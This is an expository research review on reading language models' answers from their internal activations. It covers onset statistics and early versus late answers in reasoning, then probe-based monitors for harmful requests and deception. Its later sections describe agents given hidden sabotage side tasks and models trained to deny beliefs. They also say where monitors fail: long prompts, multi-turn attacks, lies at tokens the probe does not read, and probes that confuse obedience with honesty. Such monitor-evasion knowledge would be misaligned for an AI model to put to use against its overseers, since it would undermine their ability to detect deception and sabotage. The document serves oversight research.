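Suppose a question has two possible answers. A probe's true accuracy is 0.50 up to token 0, then rises by 0.01 per token and levels off at 0.90. If every measured score equals the true accuracy, five reasonable criteria give these onsets:

| Criterion | Accuracy required | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% test against chance, 100 texts | 0.59 | Token 9 |
| The same test, 1,000 texts | 0.527 | Token 3 |
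| The same test, 10,000 texts | 0.508 | Token 1 |
| Halfway between chance and the highest score | 0.70 | Token 20 |
| 80% accuracy | 0.80 | Token 30 |

Adding test texts moves the apparent decision eight tokens earlier, even though the model is the same in every row. The 80% criterion does not depend on the number of texts in this way, but the threshold is arbitrary, and a better probe would reach it at an earlier token.

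Measured scores also fluctuate, so the first position to pass a test is often a false alarm. If the answer is absent from 20 positions and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one position passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Requiring several consecutive positions to pass reduces false alarms, but it helps less when neighbouring scores share errors.

Smoothing accuracy across tokens can place the onset before the answer was readable. Suppose accuracy jumps from 0.50 to 1.00 at token 50, and each score is replaced with the average of the 11 tokens centred on it. The average at token 45 includes token 50, so it rises to 0.545, and with enough texts a test against chance would place the onset there. A threshold of 0.60 would place it at token 47, and a threshold of 0.80 at token 51. Averaging only the current token and the ten before it can delay the onset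 but cannot move it earlier.

The rise may also be an average of sudden jumps that happen at different tokens in different texts, in which case the texts share no single onset.

### Why a significant cluster does not date an effect

Neuroscientists often compare two conditions with a cluster-based permutation test. The test groups neighbouring time points that pass a threshold and adds up their test statistics. It then shuffles the condition labels many times to see how large a sum chance can produce. Because the resulting p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, it can support the claim that the conditions differ, but not that they begin to differ at the cluster's first point. *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* (Sassenhagen and Draschkow, 2019) warned that researchers often date the onset this way anyway. In their simulation, the cluster's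 first point came before the true onset in more than 20% of runs.

*Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) compared cluster-based permutation tests with five other methods on simulated EEG, with a true onset at 160 milliseconds and 50 trials per condition. The cluster method was typically 34 milliseconds late and almost never early, perhaps because this simulation used a single electrode and artificial noise. The maximum-statistic correction, which Groppe, Urbach and Kutas used, was typically 44 milliseconds late. A popular method that controls the false discovery rate was typically only 22 milliseconds late, but 32% of its estimates were too early. An algorithm that searches directly for a change in the series had the smallest average error, about 25 milliseconds. But it reports a change even when there is none, so researchers need to establish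 separately that an effect exists.

Rousselet also argues that a separate p-value for every time point would not solve the problem. An onset is a lasting absence of an effect followed by its lasting presence, and separate tests establish neither. A non-significant result is not evidence of absence, and the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not be significant. In the example with 100 texts, the result is non-significant at token 8, with 58 correct answers, and significant at token 9, with 59.

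The documentation of FieldTrip, a software toolbox for analysing brain recordings, explains why the amount of data matters. The test statistic for a difference between two conditions is

t = √N · (mean₁ − mean₂) / standard deviation

so it grows with the number of trials N even if the effect stays the same. As FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* points out, more trials allow earlier detection but do not make the effect start earlier. Researchers may report that the conditions differ, or that they differ within a window chosen in advance.

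FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?* adds that a thresholded test can show when an effect becomes detectable. To estimate when the effect starts, researchers should model the rise, for instance by fitting a line to it and finding where the line crosses zero. This works in the example above because the rise is straight, so a line fitted to tokens 10 to 30 reaches 0.50 at token 0. Using fewer texts would make that estimate noisier but not systematically later.

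Comparing two onsets is often safer than dating one. In Rousselet's simulations, the bias cancelled out when two groups had similar signals and both onsets were estimated with the same method. Showing that an answer becomes readable earlier for easy questions than for hard ones may therefore be easier than dating either onset, as long as the probe works about equally well on both kinds of question once the answer is present.

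### From the next few words to a chain of sums

Early research on how far ahead language models plan tested much shorter distances than a whole chain of reasoning. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single vector from the last token of a passage in GPT-J-6B and inserted it into an unrelated prompt optimised to reveal the vector's contents. At the best layer, this recovered the token after the next one 48% of the time, more than twice as often as a baseline that used only common word pairs. The vector at the token before "New" may therefore already contain "York". However, completing a familiar phrase requires little planning, and the test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

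How far ahead the activations carry information seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe for a particular answer. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

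The activations before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one when a task required looking ahead, but the shared information was concentrated near the next token when local grammar was enough. The compression discards detail, so the values can be compared within one experiment, but a low value does not show that the model has no plan.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, turned the question into one about written reasoning. Their problems consisted of short equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, followed by a request for A. They trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 more. The onset for a variable was the first token at which the best layer's accuracy exceeded 0.90:

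onset(v) = min { t : max over l of acc(t, l, v) > 0.90 }

In Qwen2.5-7B, B passed this threshold within its own equation in the prompt, while A passed it only after the model had worked out B in its written reasoning. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step sums before they begin to write and longer ones while writing.

Some of these dates depend on the threshold. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy for A reached 72.5% before the reasoning began, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits, so a test against chance would have placed A's onset in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy for B reached 86.5% in the prompt, so the 90% threshold placed B's onset in the reasoning, 15 tokens later than in most of the other models. A threshold of 85% would have placed it in the prompt there too. Readers can see this because Kudo and colleagues report the highest accuracy both before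 and after the reasoning begins.

### Easy answers appear early and multi-step answers late

When a model can answer a question without written reasoning, a probe can often predict its answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small Gemma and Qwen models at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. When the task was to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, probes at the best layer predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every model. For logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before its first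 reasoning token.

Answers that depend on a series of steps appear much later. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed reasoning on 12 tasks, including one where the model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or an odd number of times in a list. A probe for the answer stayed near 50% after each digit the model counted except the last, after which it exceeded 90%. The whole list was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have counted ahead, but the probe showed no sign of this.

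*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reached a similar result without probes. It stopped two Qwen2.5 models after the first step of their reasoning on school maths problems and asked for the answer. The models gave the correct answer at that point for fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found both patterns in the same models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of reasoning: an attention probe, a forced answer (interrupting the model and asking for its answer), and a second language model that read the text. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the second model's predictions became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science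 questions, the accuracy of all three started near chance and generally rose at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy curve and the second model's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues describe the reasoning on easy questions as "performative" because the model keeps writing out its deliberation after its answer is available.

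The three methods date different events. A forced answer shows when the model can answer if asked, but the interruption also gives it several more tokens of computation to work out the answer. The attention probe combines all tokens so far, so success at token 500 shows that the answer was readable somewhere in the first 500. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance in this study, so a researcher who used only those would have reported no early answer. The second model could reply "N/A" when the text did not yet indicate an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. Its late success shows when the reasoning made the answer explicit, rather than when a capable reader could have guessed it.

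*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses another criterion, the point at which the model's predicted answer stops changing. This point can be identified only in hindsight, and chance agreement makes it slightly too early. If the predictions were random among k options until the real decision, an average of 1/(k − 1) checks immediately before the decision would match the final answer by chance. That is one check for yes-or-no questions and a third of a check for four-option questions.

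### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain information about that name, so a probe can decode the final answer there even if the model had not settled on it earlier. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this effect in puzzles with several named candidates. In Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy was at chance (18%) sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the name, it had fallen back to 39%, which makes it unlikely that the model kept a lasting record of a decision in the form the probe had learned.

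Han and colleagues then read the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. They used only solutions that ended correctly and in which the right answer had not yet appeared. At the same positions, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned, M, and another to predict the final answer, F. They compared each with its own chance level:

gap = [acc(M) − chance(M)] − [acc(F) − chance(F)]

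The difference between the two differences was (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70, for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B. To check whether the probe for F was too weak, the researchers added an artificial answer signal to the Qwen activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.317. The probe could still have missed a fainter signal or one in a different form.

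An exploratory intervention by Han and colleagues supports the distinction. They replaced the vector before one candidate's name with a vector from before another's. The model then mentioned the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement, so the vector largely controlled the next name but had little apparent effect on the final answer.

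Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe that covered all the reasoning so far. At positions where the next option letter mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.63, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by only 0.23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting the correct option.

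The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU are therefore unlikely to reflect only the next word. The puzzles gave the opposite result, but the reason is unclear because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried the MMLU method on the puzzles, but some of the probes for the next mention failed to train. They rightly do not count those failures as evidence that the information was missing.

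### Predictable, represented or used

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer from features of the prompt, so a correct prediction long before the model states its answer doesn't show that the model has already worked it out. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and a probe predicts whether each answer will be correct. If half the questions are easy, a probe that detects only difficulty will predict "correct" for the easy questions and "wrong" for the hard ones, and will be right 75% of the time.

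The planned answer letters that Tang, Duan and Cai studied raise a similar possibility. For their main probing results, they told the models to spread the correct answers roughly evenly over A, B, C and D across a set of questions. If a model did this by rotating the letters, the letters it had already used would help a probe predict the next one.

One way to measure this kind of predictability is to give the same text to a different model. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) sampled many alternative continuations from each token of Llama-3.2-3B's responses to maths questions and recorded how often each final answer resulted. They trained linear probes to predict this distribution. The error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with those of Gemma-2-2B reading the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error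 of 0.85.

Most of the information was therefore available to another capable reader, though Llama's activations seemed to add some. The evidence is limited because there were only ten questions and Gemma is a smaller model. The probes were also trained and tested on different tokens of the same responses, and neighbouring tokens often have similar distributions.

To show that a model relies on a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. At the positions they had probed, Kudo and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with vectors from a problem with a different B. The final answer always changed to match when B had been readable from the replaced vectors, and never changed when it had not. When they repeated the replacement but forced the model to continue from the original written reasoning, the answer matched that reasoning every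 time. The model apparently used its early value of B to write the reasoning, then took its final answer from what it had written.

Cox and colleagues took their probe from activations at the colon before the reasoning, but added its direction to the activations at every token after the colon. This changed the models' answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. The result shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model is writing, but not that the model relies on what it had stored at the colon. Changing only the colon's activations would test that reliance more directly.

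Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need it. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly, so an answer that is readable in advance can still change.

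Zur and colleagues used steering to find out when a model settles on an answer. In one example, Llama was working out the profit or loss on a book. Steering it towards a different answer often worked until token 114, where it wrote "loss", and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with how often the model reached that other answer without steering (0.57). The model settled the answer by randomly sampling the word "loss", so a probe at token 113 could at best have estimated the probability of that word.

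A probe can also put weight on information that has little effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B at the last token of prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few of its many learned features. They ranked 16,384 of these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this was more than the two or so expected by chance.

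Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers had selected the shared features for their effect on the output. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with the shared features reversing 12% of answers and the probe's features 8.5%. The probe's features therefore had some influence on the answers, but their weights in the probe were a poor guide to how much.

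### Predictions can be useful without a cause

For someone who only wants to predict the answer, it may matter little whether a probe detects a decision, a fact the model remembers or an easy question, because the probe can save tokens in each case. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues used early signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. It did so on up to 16.2% of questions, and overall accuracy fell by 0.03.

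A practical stopping rule has to use positions that can be identified while the model is still writing. "Sixteen tokens before the answer" and "a quarter of the way through the reasoning" can be located only after the model has finished. Stopping at the first confident prediction, like taking the maximum score, produces more false alarms in longer responses, so the rule's error rate has to be measured over complete responses rather than single positions. The reason for the probe's success also matters when the questions change, because a probe that had learned to recognise easy questions could look accurate on MMLU and fail on a set of only hard questions.

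## Probes that monitor models in use

Developers also run probes on models in public use to flag requests for dangerous help and deceptive replies. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. But a probe's errors in this setting affect users, and those errors depend heavily on which tokens the probe reads and how it combines them.

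### From token scores to a decision

A monitoring probe gives each token a score. A rule such as the mean or the maximum combines the scores into one number, which the system compares with a threshold. Above the threshold, the system may stop the reply or refer the exchange to a stronger classifier, usually another language model. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, wrote the cost of such a system as

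cost per exchange = cost of probe + f × cost of classifier

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the probe refers. They ignored harmful exchanges because these make up so little of the traffic. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms, but it cannot correct the misses, because those exchanges never reach it.

The main difficulty is that training labels describe whole exchanges, while the system has to decide token by token. Suppose a reply is harmless for 500 tokens and harmful for the next 20. The label "harmful" covers all 520, so a probe trained to predict it at every token learns from 500 misleading examples. A monitor that reads only the user's prompt can classify it after the last token, but it still has to learn which tokens justify the label.

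### Long prompts in the Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes of this second kind, designed to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer prompts filled with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

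| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention (the chosen probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
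| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |

The two linear probes had the same kind of training and differed only in how they combined token scores afterwards. The mean diluted a short request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The moving average updates at each token as

m(t) = 0.5 · s(t) + 0.5 · m(t − 1)

so the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight. Its highest value is therefore close to a maximum over very short stretches of text, and in a long prompt some harmless stretch is likely to score highly. The chosen probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result.

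In Kramár and colleagues' results, the ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 87.88% of attacks, although they write that it over-triggers on such prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses to 1.34%. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and an attention probe could learn to use it. But activations from prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The chosen probe had a similar overall error after training on short prompts alone.

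The thresholds also came from a validation set that contained only short, single-turn attacks and harmless prompts. The table therefore shows how well each rule worked with a threshold carried over from short texts. The mean probe might still have ranked long attacks above long harmless prompts, with nearly all the scores below the threshold. An AUROC for the long prompts alone would show whether that happened.

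Which probe ranks best depends on how each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack and the moving-average probe caught nearly all of them, but the mean probe had the lower weighted error, at 6.18% compared with 8.63%. The probe they chose had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, had 2.04%.

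The table's percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 such conversations. If so, the moving-average probe flagged 46 of them, the chosen probe 7, and the mean probe 5. The difference between 46 and 7 is much too large to be chance, but the difference between 7 and 5 could easily be chance.

Even a false-positive rate of 1.23% is too high for blocking every prompt the probe flags. If one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million such prompts the chosen probe would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks and flag about 12,300 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore studied a system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to a language model. With 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system had a lower error than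 either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Learning token decisions from exchange labels

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is Anthropic's system for detecting attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its probe checks a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes the mismatch between labels and decisions unavoidable. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to address the mismatch.

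They first average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, giving z̄(t), so that one high token has less influence. They then weight the error at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

loss = Σ w(t) · error(t), where w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(u))

Here error(t) is the cross-entropy between the prediction at t and the label for the exchange. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. With equal weights, the probe would do best to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, since half of its examples there are labeled "harmful". Suppose also that, in the harmful exchange, 500 windows in the opening score −4 and 20 later windows score +2. With equal weights, the opening would get 96% of the total weight, but under the formula it gets about 6%. Rating the opening as harmless therefore adds little to the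 probe's loss.

In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the windows that look most harmful. This suits a system in which a single flag can end the reply. On recorded attacks, a probe trained with either change did better than one trained with neither, and a probe trained with both did best.

Anthropic ran the complete system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe referred about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the referred exchanges. The probe can have a fairly low threshold because most exchanges it refers are not refused. For referred exchanges, the final score combines the probe and the classifier with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

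Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe's design on exchanges cut off at 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about prompts as long as those in the Gemini study. They also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success, and a flag would come too late if the model had already written the dangerous part.

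Technical terms can also score highly in a harmless conversation between experts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) tried to reduce such false alarms by relying on agreement among several windows. During training, the score for an exchange is the mean of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and a penalty discourages uneven scores within harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong baselines did. This gain is relative, so a detection rate of 60% would rise to about 81%. AUROC rose only from 97.4% to about 98.2%, which makes it a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates.

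It is less clear that agreement between windows explains the gain. In He and colleagues' formula, a new window begins at every token, so neighbouring windows overlap. If one token scores +24 and all the others −1, the 16 windows that contain the high token each average 0.56. The eight highest windows then also average 0.56, so a single token makes the exchange look harmful. When the probe is in use, it relies on a moving average, so eight windows do not have to agree then either. The method may help mainly by spreading the training signal over more positions than the softmax weighting does.

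The size of the benefit varied too. On chemical-weapons tests, He and colleagues measured performance with a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. Their method raised the score from 73.5% to 76.2% in Qwen3-8B, well beyond the variation between runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, a difference of about one standard deviation. The probe still performed worse on long, harmless conversations full of technical terms.

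### Which tokens deception probes read

A request for a weapon usually contains recognisable words, but a lie can look exactly like an honest answer, so deception probes try to detect something about the model that is missing from the text. The most widely copied design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training data for this design contain each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.

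The probe trains on every token of the statement except the last five. The sentence could still become true or false after "The blue whale is the", so those words don't determine the label. In use, the probe scores each token of the model's reply and averages the scores.

Leaving out the final tokens prevents the probe from learning whether the statement is true, but the probe might learn only which instruction came before the statement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested related probes on inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. A high AUROC on instructed deception is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

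Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of tokens affects AUROC. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, layers and token selections. The token selections included the first five tokens of the reply, all but the last ten, and only the chat-format tokens. Token selection explained 0.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the pair of instructions explained 70.6%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 0.3% and 71.0%.

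These results suggest that developers should focus on the training instructions before they adjust the token selection. But the study selected tokens only from around the same short reply, and its probes averaged over those tokens. It did not compare replies with prompts, or averaging with taking the maximum.

Larger changes in position can matter much more. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe that predicted from the prompt's last token whether the reply would be deceptive had a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on deceptive and honest cases, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the reply's tokens reached 0.93.

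A monitor that read only the prompt would have missed nearly all of this deception. The model may have decided to deceive only while writing the reply, leaving nothing to detect earlier. The probe on the reply may also have relied partly on what the model had already written. But a position that is poor for detection can still be good for intervention, since Luikham's vectors from the last prompt token worked better for changing the model's behaviour than vectors from the reply.

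The best way to use the reply's tokens also depends on which tokens carry the evidence. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic-regression probes for deception had an AUROC of 0.722 on new kinds of data when they averaged over the reply, and 0.571 when they read only its last token. Probes for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, did better when they read only the last token. These replies followed a template, and the sycophantic and candid versions differed mainly in the final word.

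### Asking a question before reading

A monitor can add a question to the text so that it doesn't rely on the model having already gathered the relevant information at some token. In the 2025 study of classifiers that use less computation, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended text asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then probed the model's activations at the last token. This worked about as well as the moving average but, by their estimate, used about 3% of the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the moving average.

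In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used the same idea to detect deception. Their probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie?" Its training examples include that question, so the probe doesn't have to transfer from ordinary replies to answers about honesty.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, applied it to agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's task. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and used the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything in the context that raises both equally.

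The probes read only the final user and assistant turn, which consists of the inserted question and answer. They read none of the tokens in which the agent did its work, so attention has to carry the relevant information forward to the question and answer. The strongest probes still had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tasks. The best language model monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 97.7%.

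On a second set of tasks, with long episodes, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to word the question to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false positives. Researchers who know what they have hidden can do this easily, but it is harder for a developer who does not know what an agent might do.

Adding a question does not always improve detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before applying its probe. For Llama models, this greatly improved detection on one dataset, helped slightly on another and had no effect on a third. For Qwen models, it made detection somewhat worse.

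### What a silent probe can mean

A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the probe would probably have detected the problem. Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm after silence = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

For long prompts in the Gemini study, the last factor is 0.9913/0.995, or 0.996, for the mean probe and 0.031 for the chosen probe. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, a prompt that the mean probe doesn't flag still has almost exactly a one in 100 chance of being an attack. For a prompt that the chosen probe doesn't flag, the chance falls to about one in 3,200.

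The miss rate is much harder to estimate for deception because researchers often do not know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training 13 models to have beliefs or behaviours that the models reveal in their written reasoning but deny in their replies. One model believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it replies that it does not know the user's gender.

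Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that the researchers had prompted ordinary models to tell. On the 13 trained models, the two earlier detectors, including the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fell to 0.50 and 0.52, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.65. At these accuracies, a detector's failure to flag a response would have been weak evidence that the model was honest.

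The activations could still have contained the information that these probes missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested probes in the same kind of setting, after training them on about 153,000 transcripts and letting them combine several layers and tokens. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%.

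When a probe stays silent, there are several possible explanations, which predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model is not deceiving | Probes at other tokens and after a question also stay low, although they detect known deception of the same kind |
| The model represents the deception at tokens the probe does not read | A probe trained at those tokens detects it without a question |
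| The model assembles the information only when asked | Probes detect it after a relevant question but not before |
| The probe detects something other than deception | Its scores follow the other feature when researchers separate the two |

A probe could easily miss a brief signal if it doesn't read every token. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflected the current or coming phrase, and a deception signal might also appear only around the false words. A probe that reads only the end of a long reply could then miss a lie in the second sentence. A probe trained at one position may also fail to detect the signal at another, so testing other tokens requires probes trained on them.

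*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can work out whether their answers are false when asked. It studied Chinese models whose training leads them to give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. The result does not show whether they represented the answers as false while writing them. If they did not, a probe on the reply would have nothing to detect, and the answers might not count as lies under Cooney and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to know that a statement is false in the context where it makes it.

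*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* provides the clearest evidence that probes can detect the wrong thing. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B was told to play characters such as a flat-earther, and either a true answer or the character's false one was inserted. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of only 0.328, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. Further tests suggested that many of the probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, with training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, reached 0.976. Some readers may not regard role-play as lying, but a probe that mistakes obedience for honesty could also miss lies that an agent is instructed to tell.

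### What to test before trusting silence

Before relying on a monitor, a developer can test it by placing the same harmful request at the beginning, middle or end of a long prompt, while keeping the surrounding harmless text the same. Kramár and colleagues did something similar, placing requests at the start, at the end and just before the last block of code. Tests of deception monitors should also include false statements early in some replies and late in others. The model itself should write these statements, since a pasted lie may not produce the same activations.

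The effect of length needs a separate test. Adding harmless text to a fixed harmful passage shows whether the monitor still detects the passage in longer inputs. Running the monitor on harmless text of the same lengths shows whether false alarms increase with length. Harmful and harmless examples also need similar lengths in the training data, or the probe may learn to use length as a clue. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for both length and number of messages in their training set.

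How a conversation is divided into turns can affect a probe's accuracy even when the total length is modest. The chosen Gemini probe missed 8.58% of short attacks but 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns. A useful test would present the same request both in a single message and spread across five, with harmless conversations of both forms for comparison. For agents, the test should include tool results and long stretches of legitimate work before any misbehaviour.

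The threshold should then come from harmless examples that resemble real use in all these respects. The threshold can change a result substantially. The original deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

Setting a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. If none of 300 independent harmless conversations triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no alarms in about 5% of such tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without an alarm.

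False alarms become more likely as an agent takes more steps in an episode, just as they do when a text has more tokens. Developers can account for this by taking the probe's highest score from each complete harmless episode and setting the threshold so that only an acceptable share of these scores exceeds it.
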